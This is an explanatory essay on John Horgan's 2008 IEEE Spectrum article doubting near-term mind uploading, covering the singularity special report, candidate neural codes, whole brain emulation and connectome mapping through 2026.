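# John Horgan's "The Consciousness Conundrum" and the case against uploading minds soon

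## What did IEEE Spectrum publish about the singularity in 2008?

"The Consciousness Conundrum" is an essay by the American science journalist John Horgan. It appeared on pages 36 to 41 of the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, as part of a special report on the technological singularity. Horgan concluded that nobody would transfer a human mind into a computer any time soon, because neuroscientists did not know how brain activity encodes thoughts and memories. He considered the belief that it would happen within a few decades closer to religion than to science.

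Horgan had made his name by doubting how much science has left to discover. According to his biography page, *About John Horgan* on Mind-Body Problems, he was a staff writer at *Scientific American* from 1986 to 1997, when the magazine fired him in a dispute over his first book. That book, *The End of Science* (1996), argued that the age of great fundamental discoveries was probably over. *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999) applied the same doubt to psychology and neuroscience. Horgan recalls in *Flashback* that its chapter on consciousness was also titled "The Consciousness Conundrum". He had worked for *IEEE Spectrum* in the 1980s and, according to a recollection of his that Mind Matters quotes, edited an article predicting that artificial intelligence would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance.

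In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (2008), Horgan wrote that he had tentatively dropped his old view that nobody would ever explain how matter makes mind. That change is relevant to "The Consciousness Conundrum," whose main case is about how soon uploading could come rather than whether it ever could.

### Two forecasts under one name

The singularity is a predicted period of very rapid change that begins when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. In the usual account, people build a machine smarter than themselves, and that machine designs a smarter one. Soon each new generation takes only days or weeks to arrive, and economic growth explodes.

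Mind uploading means transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer, so that the person lives on as software. It is distinct from the singularity, but the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity in 2008, combined the two. In his account, people would first merge with their machines through brain implants, a process Horgan called bionic convergence, and would end as "immortal software-based humans". Horgan and the magazine used the term singularitarians for people who expected the singularity, usually within decades.

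Either forecast could come true without the other. Engineers might build a machine smarter than any person without learning how to read even one memory from a brain. An upload of an ordinary person would at first be no smarter than that person.

Uploading depends on the brain, while building a clever machine may not. A human brain contains roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons. Each receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them out along a fiber called an axon. The signals cross to the next cell at a junction called a synapse, mostly through chemicals. Horgan put the number of these connections in the quadrillions (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion), while two neuroscientists writing in the same issue put it at a couple of hundred trillion. Horgan started from the largest number of connections a neuron can have, about 100,000, which probably explains the difference.

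A neuron signals with a spike, a pulse of about a tenth of a volt that lasts a thousandth of a second. One spike looks much like another, so what a spike conveys must depend on which neuron fired, how often and when. The neural code is the set of rules by which spikes and other brain activity become perceptions, memories and intentions. Horgan thought uploaders would need this code and did not have it.

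### An introduction that took sides

IEEE Spectrum stated its own position in *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to its special report. The editor Glenn Zorpette wrote that the idea that some people now alive will live indefinitely was simply wrong, and that "we all know it's wrong". He complained of bold extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience, and he noted that the predicted dates always fell early enough to save the people making the predictions. This is a fair reason for suspicion, though it has no bearing on whether the dates are right. Zorpette also repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks". Horgan ended his article with almost the same joke, which he took from the novelist Ken MacLeod, and The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) presented that passage as his bottom line.

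Zorpette was far more hopeful about conscious machines. He described the brain as a very powerful and very odd computer, and he expected engineers to re-create all its functions eventually, including consciousness. He disputed the timing. He remarked that a computer that became conscious 400 years from now would be of little interest to someone obsessed with their own mortality.

The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi (2008) took a similar view in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, answering yes, "eventually". They held that consciousness depends on integrated information, roughly the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera chip with a million light sensors can enter an enormous number of states, but each sensor works alone, so on this theory the chip is not conscious. The theory does not require language, memory or emotion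 for consciousness, and Koch and Tononi proposed to test a machine by asking it to describe pictures. But they did not expect models of the brain to produce a conscious machine in the next few decades. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm by 1986, and more than twenty years later nobody had a working model of how they functioned together.

Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from the premise that people are already machines in his contribution to the special report, *The Singularity* (2008). He saw no reason in principle why silicon and steel could not support human-level intelligence, emotion and consciousness. He strongly suspected that this would not happen before 2030, and he listed four childlike abilities that a machine would need first, which might take ten years or a hundred. He also doubted there would be a single moment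 of takeoff. He expected machines to improve over generations and people to build the new parts into their own bodies, leaving no purely human "us" for the machines to overthrow.

In *Reverse engineering the brain*, the journalist Sally Adee (2008) reported on people who had begun the practical work of mapping brains. She followed David Adler, whose electron microscopes could produce the wiring diagram of an advanced microprocessor. Researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute wanted his help in doing the same for a brain, starting with the fruit fly's. A map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them is now called a connectome.

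### Growth, extrapolation and very small machines

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the IEEE Spectrum issue, George Mason University economist Robin Hanson argued that the economy has mostly grown at steady rates, with a very few abrupt jumps between them. During some two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming populations did.

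Hanson wrote that another jump of that size would make the world economy double in somewhere between a week and a month. He guessed at a date by counting the doublings in each era. There were nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so the next jump might already be overdue. Comparison with a much earlier era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times, suggested "around 2075". His arithmetic is loose, since speeding up a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months, and six more doublings at 15 years each would end close to 2100. A more serious weakness is that the pattern rests on two jumps, plus two older ones that Hanson called very speculative. He agreed that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but thought it would also be foolish to ignore them.

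Hanson argued that an invention that replaced human labor would affect the whole economy at once, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Advanced nanotechnology would only lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which came to less than a tenth of the American economy. He thought the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain's parts and connections closely enough to behave as that brain does. The emulations would only need to do most mental work as well as people, and copies would need to be cheap. In Hanson's account, uploading comes first and causes the explosion in growth, while other writers expected superhuman machines to come first and make uploading possible.

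In *Singular Simplicity*, Alfred Nordmann (2008), a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, denied that technical progress had sped up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of computing. He argued that the sharp rise in productivity charts after 1750 reflected the spread of capitalism, and that economic growth is not the same as technical progress.

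This is weak evidence, since a different choice of inventions would support a different conclusion, and several readers offered one in the comments. A reader signing as TomC made a better objection, that a history of acceleration would support the singularity but isn't necessary to it, because the singularity depends on whether anyone can build a machine that improves itself. On the narrower question of recent growth, though, Hanson unexpectedly agreed with Nordmann. He also found little sign in the figures for 1950 to 2003 that growth was accelerating, but he expected the next change to come as a jump.

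Nordmann's second and stronger complaint was that singularitarians took Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, and applied it to other fields without justification. His example was the brain-machine interface. In 2002 people could use one to send a computer 2 bits a minute, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. If that growth continued, people would be able to send thoughts as fast as speech by 2020. But sending each bit took great concentration, and Nordmann wrote that to remove that effort, researchers would have to know much more about how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain. His engineering argument comes close to Horgan's own point.

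Many singularitarians expected nanobots, robots far smaller than a cell, to repair the body and perhaps to swim through the brain and read out its contents. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had imagined such devices as rigid gears and motors that assemble things atom by atom. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, the physicist Richard Jones (2008) first described the scale of the job, noting that a human cell has about 100 trillion atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells. His main objection, which Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* quotes at length, was that rigid machines might work only in the cold and in a vacuum. Inside the body, at that scale, water behaves like thick molasses, molecules batter everything at random, and surfaces stick together. The molecular machines that work in living cells are soft. Jones expected no transhumanist rapture "in the next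 century, anyway".

The magazine overstated Jones's argument. Its contents page and the press release reproduced in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) both said that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, soon pointed out that Jones had not written that. In an earlier book, he had said he did not think Drexler's approach fundamentally contradicted any physical law. Zorpette's introduction also mentions a piece by the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold, and groups him with Jones and Nordmann among the authors who explained where singularitarian visions were shortsighted.

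The issue also included two lighter items, a profile and a survey. Tekla Perry profiled Kurzweil and the MIT physicist Neil Gershenfeld through a 16-year-old graduate student who had worked with both. Kurzweil expected virtual worlds to compete with physical reality and finally replace it, while Gershenfeld wanted to make physical matter as programmable as software. The technology figures in the survey agreed on very little. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's Law is named, called himself a skeptic and admitted that he did not know why. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would arrive in the next couple of centuries. The simulation researcher John Casti thought the idea was sound and only the timing was uncertain. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, expected people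 to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, but he thought no runaway would follow because exponential growth always runs out of resources.

### Vinge's five routes

The editors gave the last word to Vinge, who expected the singularity to come through some combination of five developments:

- superhuman artificial intelligence in computers;
- intelligence amplification, in which interfaces between people and computers make the people smarter;
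- biomedical improvement of the brain itself;
- the internet, once humanity with its networks and databases amounts to a superhuman being;
- "Digital Gaia", in which the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects does so.

Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He stood by that in 2008, provided the world avoided a catastrophe, and again in his 2010 talk notes, *The Technological Singularity*. He accepted Nordmann's warning that anyone who forecasts from trends invites embarrassment. He also accepted that if Brooks was right to question whether computation describes thought at all, the objection might be fatal to part of the program. But he weighed these points against the steady improvement of hardware and the number of separate routes to the singularity. He also took seriously a "hard takeoff", in which one experiment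 succeeds and transforms the world within hours. In the passage that Gizmodo excerpted, he based this on the speed of malicious software and an analogy with early humans, who changed things far faster than other animals could, though neither is strong evidence about machines that nobody had built.

None of the five routes requires anyone to upload a mind. Yet after describing Kurzweil's immortal software people, Horgan wrote that, according to Vinge, "it" would happen no later than 2030. Vinge had given that date for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. A reader who knew only Horgan's essay would have thought the two predictions had the same deadline.

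The Foresight Institute judged the overall tone skeptical, which is true of when contributors expected things to happen but much less true of what they thought possible. Several combined skepticism with belief, dismissing uploading within their lifetimes but assuming that machines would one day be conscious.

| Author | What the author expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Zorpette | Conscious machines, but no uploading in time for people now alive | Not within about 25 years |
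| Horgan | No uploading any time soon | No date |
| Koch and Tononi | Conscious machines, though not soon through brain models | Eventually |
| Brooks | Human-level, conscious machines, arriving gradually | Probably not before 2030 |
| Hanson | Brain emulations and a leap in economic growth | Perhaps around 2075 |
| Jones | Useful nanotechnology, more biological than robotic | No "rapture" within a century |
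| Nordmann | No singularity on the evidence of past trends | No date |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence by one or more of five routes | By 2030 |

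## Why did Horgan think uploading must wait for the neural code?

Horgan did not number the steps of his argument. In order, they are roughly these:

1. A computer as fast as a brain will not have a mind just because it is fast. It also needs the brain's software.
2. That software is the neural code, and neuroscientists do not know it. There may be no single code to discover.
3. Every brain is unique and keeps changing, so what scientists learn from some brains will not let them read another.
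4. Nobody can record a whole living brain in anything like the detail that uploading would need.
5. So uploading is not close, and people who expect it within decades are relying on faith.

Most of this was reasonable in 2008. The weakness is Horgan's undefended assumption that we must be able to read a mind before we can copy it.

### The estimate of the brain's speed

Many singularitarians based their confidence on a short calculation. They assumed that the brain has a quadrillion synapses, that each handles 10 spikes a second, and that every spike counts as one operation, which gives 10 quadrillion operations a second. In the part of the essay that Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum* (2008) reproduced, Horgan agreed that supercomputers would pass this figure within a decade if trends continued. IBM's Blue Gene/P could in theory reach 3 quadrillion, though no customer had yet ordered the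 884,736 processors this would take. By 2016, when Horgan revised the essay as Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, some machines had passed 10 quadrillion.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Horgan's earlier article on the subject, *The Myth of Mind Control* (2004), assumed one spike per synapse per second, which gave one quadrillion operations. The tenfold difference matters little because computers improve so quickly. Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at Britain's Open University, raised a more serious objection, that the calculation counts only spikes. He suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below the neuron and the synapse, through genetic, hormonal and other processes, so its total power could be many orders of magnitude greater.

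Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) quantified this possibility in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report that grew out of a May 2007 workshop held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The table gives their estimates for the three levels of detail that most participants thought an emulation would need. The years are the earliest in which $1 million would buy enough processing power. The first year in each range assumes progress at the pace of supercomputers, and the second at the pace of ordinary computers.

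| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Multiple of the 10-quadrillion estimate | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 100 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also voltages, currents and ion channels | 10²² | 1 million | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 billion | 2044 to 2087 |

These figures are rough, and the inputs for the simplest model actually multiply to 10¹⁹. Still, judging by them, Rose may well have been right about the popular estimate, though his objection seems mostly to change the date when a model could run. At the pace supercomputers are improving, even a model that followed the distribution of protein complexes inside cells could run by 2063, but one that followed single molecules could not run until 2111.

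Horgan replied that speed is not enough, because hardware is useless without software. By his account, singularitarians agreed, and they expected scientists to reverse engineer the brain's software in the next couple of decades. On this point, he disagreed with them less than the essay's tone suggests. In his answer to the website Edge that year, Horgan called himself "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the neural code "within the next few decades". He did not expect the code to explain consciousness to everyone's satisfaction. He compared it to quantum mechanics, which lets physicists predict and control things even though it leaves deep puzzles unsolved.

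### The candidate codes

The oldest candidate is the rate code, in which only the number of spikes in a given period matters. In the 1930s the British physiologist Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels and found that they fired faster as the stimulus grew stronger, up to 200 times a second. Researchers later found rate codes in many animals, including people. Horgan considered the rate code a crude way to convey information and compared it to communicating only by humming at different pitches.

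A temporal code also uses the timing of the spikes. Horgan gives an example with six time slots, where 1 marks a slot with a spike and 0 marks a slot without one. The sequences 010101 and 100011 both contain three spikes, so they are the same signal in a rate code. They can be different signals in a temporal code because the spikes occur at different times. There are 20 ways to place three spikes in six slots, and a rate code treats them all as the same signal.

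Over six slots, the spike count can take seven values, from 0 to 6, so it carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits of information. (It carries less in practice, since the seven counts are unlikely to be equally common.) Timing allows 2⁶ = 64 patterns, or 6 bits. The biophysicist William Bialek calculated that temporal coding would bring the brain close to the Shannon limit, the theoretical maximum information a given physical system can carry. Some neuroscientists suspected that temporal codes dominate in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions. Neurons there fire only once or twice a second on average, so a count of their spikes over a short period conveys very little.

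A train of spikes could carry 6 bits without other neurons using them, but there is good evidence that the brain uses the timing of some cells' spikes. The blog post *IEEE on The Singularity* (Thinking as Hobby, 2008) gives the example of the barn owl, which finds its prey by sound. A sound reaches the nearer ear first, so neurons on that side fire slightly earlier, and the owl's brain uses the difference to work out the direction. Temporal codes are therefore not confined to higher thought, and scientists already understand at least one fairly well.

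A population code carries information in the joint activity of many neurons. Gerald Edelman proposed one version, neural Darwinism, in which the sight of an animal sets off a competition between groups of neurons that represent a dog, a cat, a weasel and so on. The group that best matches the input wins. Another version involves synchronous oscillations, in which many neurons fire at the same rate and at the same moments. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that oscillations at 40 cycles a second play a key part in consciousness. Wolf Singer, who did much to win support for synchrony, thought the brain probably used many other codes as well.

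The opposite extreme is the "grandmother cell", a single neuron devoted to one person or thing. Theorists had long treated the idea as a joke. Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried revived it with recordings from epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains to guide surgery. Horgan reported in 2004 that a neuron in one patient fired only in response to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton: a line drawing, a presidential portrait and a group photograph. The patient probably had other neurons that responded to Clinton, because an electrode would be very unlikely to land on the only one among billions. The result suggests that fairly small groups of cells can represent a particular person.

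These codes do not exclude one another, and the brain may use all of them. Koch doubted that neuroscientists would find anything as simple and universal as the genetic code. He said the code for hearing differs from the code for smell, partly because speech sounds change within a fraction of a second while smells come and go slowly. He thought there might be no general principle except that brains are very adaptable and develop new codes when necessary.

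Horgan took this as bad news for uploaders, but a neural code that isn't universal could still be breakable. The blogger at Thinking as a Hobby replied that the brain must follow regular principles of some kind, since otherwise it would work at random or be too complicated for anyone ever to understand. Koch was more optimistic than his role in the essay suggests. When Horgan asked him in *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest to Crack Consciousness* whether scientists would ever crack the neural code, Koch's answer began with "Of course".

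### Reading one particular brain

Even if scientists knew the codes, they would still have to record the signals. Horgan stressed that implanted electrodes were the only precise way to observe and stimulate neurons in a living brain. Surgeons have to drill through the skull to insert them, which risks infection and brain damage. Engineers were trying softer materials, sticky coatings and hollow electrodes that release growth factors, so that neurons would grow around them. Uploading through electrodes would take far more than this. The neuroscientist Bruce McNaughton, whose work Horgan had described in 2004, recorded from rats with up to 50 electrodes, while a human brain has billions of neurons. Singularitarians answered that nanobots would replace electrodes, but such nanobots did not exist.

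McNaughton's work with rats also shows how personal a neural code can be. Once a rat had learned a maze, its neurons fired in the same pattern on every run, and often while it slept. But the same maze produced a different pattern in another rat, and even in the same rat after McNaughton's team moved the maze to another room. He thought scientists might at best compile a dictionary for one person, by recording all of her neurons for years along with everything she did and everything she said she was thinking. The dictionary would need constant revision and would be useless for anyone else.

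Rose went further with a thought experiment that Horgan used in the Scientific American version. Suppose a "cerebroscope" could record everything happening in Rose's brain, at every scale, as he watched a red bus come down the street. Rose argued that scientists still could not tell from the recording what he felt, because his response depends on his brain's whole history, including a day in childhood when a bus almost ran him over. They would need a record of his entire life and of the society around him, since he would feel differently about buses if terrorists had just attacked one. Horgan concluded that each psyche is "fundamentally irreducible, unpredictable, inexplicable" and could not be extracted and moved to another medium.

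This is a strong argument against mind reading, but the conclusion about moving a mind does not follow from it. The childhood accident and any news Rose has heard about terrorism affect him now only because they left traces in him. Someone who wants to interpret his brain activity has to know what caused those traces, but a sufficiently exact copy of his brain would contain them and respond to the bus as he does.

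### Copying without decoding

Hanson made this case in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum as Horgan's essay. He proposed copying the brain instead of trying to understand the mind. Engineers would scan one person's brain finely enough to show the location and type of every part of every neuron, then combine the scan with models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, nobody would have to know what any neuron's spikes meant.

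In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a later interview with Horgan, Hanson explained this with an analogy. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new computer can study the program, guess how it works and write a new one. Or the programmer can make the new computer imitate the old one, so the old program runs even if nobody understands it.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the same idea an explicit hypothesis. They wrote that to emulate a brain, people need a database of its low-level details and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but don't need to know why a piece of cortex is organized as it is. Crick and Koch's oscillations, for example, may turn out to be important. But they arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, so a correct simulation of those would oscillate too, even if its builders had no theory of what oscillations do. The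 same reasoning applies to the other candidate codes, so the emulation reply seriously weakens Horgan's argument.

Scanning also avoids the problem with electrodes, because the most plausible methods start with a dead brain, which technicians preserve with chemicals and cut into pieces for the microscope.

Horgan's 2004 article already contained the distinction he needed, between imitating neurons and decoding memories. The biomedical engineer Theodore Berger was building chips to imitate the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory, and had tested his methods on slices of rat brain. Berger said that his chips could reproduce how neurons there change inputs into outputs, but that this was "very different" from finding the memory of someone's grandmother in a series of impulses, which he said nobody could do. Hanson's plan needs the ability that Berger expected to have,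 extended to the whole brain, but doesn't require finding memories in impulses.

Horgan's argument still largely holds for bionic convergence. An implant that gave its owner instant knowledge of a language would have to write that knowledge into a living brain in a form the brain could use, and copying doesn't remove that requirement. Cochlear implants are a partial exception. They feed crude signals to the auditory nerve, and patients' brains adapt well enough that some deaf people can talk on the telephone. But their brains still have to learn to interpret the signals, whereas a ready-made memory is supposed to make learning unnecessary.

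Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, a post to a transhumanist mailing list, said that the obstacle to uploading was scanning, not the neural code. He thought the cortex probably runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that most of its complexity comes from what a person has learned. He compared it to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose basic algorithm is far shorter than a description of the system after millions of games. On this view, uploading doesn't depend on finding a magically complex master code, and once people can record every synapse in a brain, the rest should be "relatively smooth sailing".

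That last part is doubtful. Hanson himself expected the models of neurons to take longer than the scans or the computers. The roundworm is also evidence against Smigrodzki, since biologists had not produced a working model from its wiring diagram alone. Hanson was still optimistic, because modelers had dealt with some types of neuron part after modest effort and he saw no reason to expect the others to be harder. But researchers tend to start with the parts that are easiest to study, so the early successes may not be typical.

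### How exact would the copy have to be?

A person can photocopy a letter without understanding it, as long as the machine picks up the ink. Nobody knows which details of a brain a copy would have to capture. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation depends on what they called scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, the larger system behaves the same way whatever the exact state of its smaller parts. A computer has scale separation because its logical operations do not depend on small variations in the current. A turbulent fluid does not, so predicting its large movements requires simulating the small ones.

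Nobody knew whether the brain has such a level. Engineers built computers to have one, which weakens Hanson's analogy with old software. Experimenters had found that stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes affect behavior. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, saw no reason to expect a scan ever to yield a functionally equivalent copy. This seems too strong, since people can think despite a great deal of noise in the brain. But Sandberg and Bostrom agreed that if no suitable level exists, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

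Participants in their workshop took an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need. Most chose the three levels in the table above, two thought less detail might do, and two thought early emulations might have to represent individual protein complexes. Rose's point about hormones and genes is more useful here, because each extra process that matters is one more thing to measure. The participants thought scans would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers, which electron microscopes can provide. But an electron microscope mainly shows shapes, and it was an open question whether anyone could infer a synapse's behavior from its shape.

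Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers have to recognize which data are relevant and test the result. They suggested testing an emulation by training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation could still do what the animal had learned.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, found the matter no more settled 17 years later. Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes uploading. They assumed uploading is feasible, but wrote that it is unclear which variables a model must include and that there is no standard set of tests for a copy. They listed dozens of candidate tests, from mazes and card sorting to questions about personal memories, and judged that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but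 not sufficient. Researchers also cannot yet, in general, decode what spikes mean, which limits tests that compare them.

The neural code would therefore be useful for checking whether a copy worked. It isn't strictly necessary for this, since people could question a copy that talked and ask the person's friends whether they recognized it. But the first copies would probably fail, and their builders would have to find out whether the fault lay in the scan, the models or some process they had left out. That would be much harder if they couldn't interpret the copy's neural activity. Horgan was probably wrong that uploading must wait for the code, though knowing the code might make uploading possible sooner.

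### Kurzweil's letter and the charge of religion

Kurzweil replied in the October 2008 issue with a letter, *The singularity: The last word*. He praised the essays by the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi, by Brooks and by Vinge, although Koch, Tononi and Brooks had doubted that conscious machines would come as soon as he expected. But he wished the magazine had chosen "skeptics who do their homework", and wrote that Horgan cited his books but seemed not to have read them and did not mention their main arguments. Even if fair, this complaint has no bearing on whether copying a brain requires decoding it.

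Horgan ended his argument by calling the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He thought it was understandable to long for transcendence in a world with so many serious problems, but he wanted engineers to work on poverty, disease and climate change instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". He was harsher in a 2009 essay, "Science Cult". In a passage that Carl Zimmer quoted in Scientific American, Horgan wrote that the last thing humanity needed was "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

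The blogger at Thinking as a Hobby found it insulting to suggest that people who try to understand the brain are neglecting real problems. James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, accepted that transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology, resembles religion. He described it as a modern form of very old hopes, which people could express only through religion, magic and spiritual practices until the Enlightenment turned them into other kinds of projects. On this account, transhumanism shares a hope with religion, but that does not make its methods religious.

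The philosopher John Messerly discussed Horgan's charge that belief in the Singularity is religious in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, an April 2016 response to the revised essay. He made the point about uniqueness more cautiously than Horgan had, as a reason to think that moving a psyche to another medium would be "exceedingly difficult". But difficulty doesn't make a project religious. A belief is more like faith if nothing could count against it, and at least some believers in emulation did not fit that description. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions their plan depended on and proposed experiments that might refute them. Horgan's charge may explain why some people accepted early dates on thin evidence, but it is not evidence that the dates were wrong.

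### What Horgan changed in 2016

Horgan kept the essay's structure, the 10-quadrillion estimate and the closing attack on the singularity as religion. He updated his age from 54 to 62. He removed Vinge and changed the deadline for the singularity from 2030 to within decades. He cut Singer, Schwartz and Berger, the account of electrodes and nanobots, and the passage in which Minsky admitted that computers could not tell cats from dogs. He also conceded that there was "some basis" for comparing brains to computers.

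After the cuts, Horgan's argument rested almost entirely on the neural code. A line under the new title read that bionic convergence and uploading "won't be possible unless we crack the neural code", and Horgan now called the code science's hardest problem. He wrote that neuroscientists "still have no idea" what it is, and he didn't mention the optimism he had expressed in 2008. He also left out emulation, although Hanson's article had appeared alongside the original essay.

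In his interview with Hanson, Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that people already understand a good deal about the eyes, ears and other organs that exchange signals with the brain, and have built working replacements for many of them. To replace the brain, he said, they would need to know only how each type of cell processes signals. Horgan then asked where an artificial intelligence would get its desires.

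## How close is neuroscience to copying a mind?

Hanson expected the models of neurons to take longer to develop than the scans or the computers, and so far he has been right. By December 2026 anatomists had mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's brain, and a supercomputer had run as many model neurons as a human brain contains. But no model could do everything that even a worm does.

### From a worm to a cubic millimeter of mouse

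In 2008 the roundworm was still the only animal with a complete connectome. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's report and counted about ten maps of whole worm nervous systems, along with complete maps of adult fruit fly brains. To make such a map, researchers photograph slices of a brain with an electron microscope, and software traces every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a job known as proofreading.

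| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Share of that animal's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | About 300 | About 6,200 | All |
| Female fruit fly, brain (FlyWire) | About 140,000 | About 50 million | All |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | 125 million | All |
| Mouse, 1 cubic millimeter of visual cortex (MICrONS) | About 120,000 | 523 million | About 0.2% |
| Human, about 1 cubic millimeter of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | About 150 million | About 0.00007% |

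The male fly's map has the most neurons of any so far. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced its first release, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reported the finished version in September 2026. The mouse sample has fewer neurons but four times as many synapses (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, the researchers also recorded how more than 70,000 of the mouse's neurons responded to videos before they cut up the tissue.

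A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 420 times as many as the male fly, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Even the cubic-millimeter maps are less finished than the table suggests, because people have proofread only a small fraction of the mouse neurons and 104 of the human ones. The next complete map will probably be of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can record its brain activity before they slice the brain. Januszewski and Jain's team has already released a preliminary dataset of one fish's brain activity and wiring.

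Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, but mouse neurons are far larger and more branched. Max Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust that put the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion. Since then, Google has released tracing software that cuts the human work about 80-fold, and other researchers have learned to swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it. Schons now thinks a first mouse connectome would cost between $100 million and a few hundred million. The National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

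A wiring diagram still lacks much of the information needed for a model. Electron microscopes show very little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has, which affect how strongly the cell responds. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the step from structure to function unsolved. Expanding the tissue may help, because researchers can stain expanded tissue for particular proteins.

### What a simulated fly can do

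Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. From the map they copied which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and this told them whether a neuron probably excites its neighbors or inhibits them. For everything else they used one equation, the same for every neuron:

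dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and T is 20 milliseconds. Each time a connected neuron fires, the input, g, changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, rising if that neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. The change then fades over several milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust, since they took the rest from earlier experiments and models.

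Researchers switched on the sugar-tasting neurons in a model of a fly's brain and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. With a strong enough signal, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Then they tested the model's predictions on living flies by using light to switch on particular neurons. Out of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would activate MN9. Ten of those 11 made flies extend the proboscis, as did 4 of the 95 types that the model had ruled out. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and in real flies they did.

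In 164 such tests, 91 percent of the predictions agreed with the experiments. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 cell types have no effect on MN9, and always predicting "no effect" would have been correct for 92 of them. Without the tests of those cell types, the figure was 84 percent, which is still remarkable for a model this crude.

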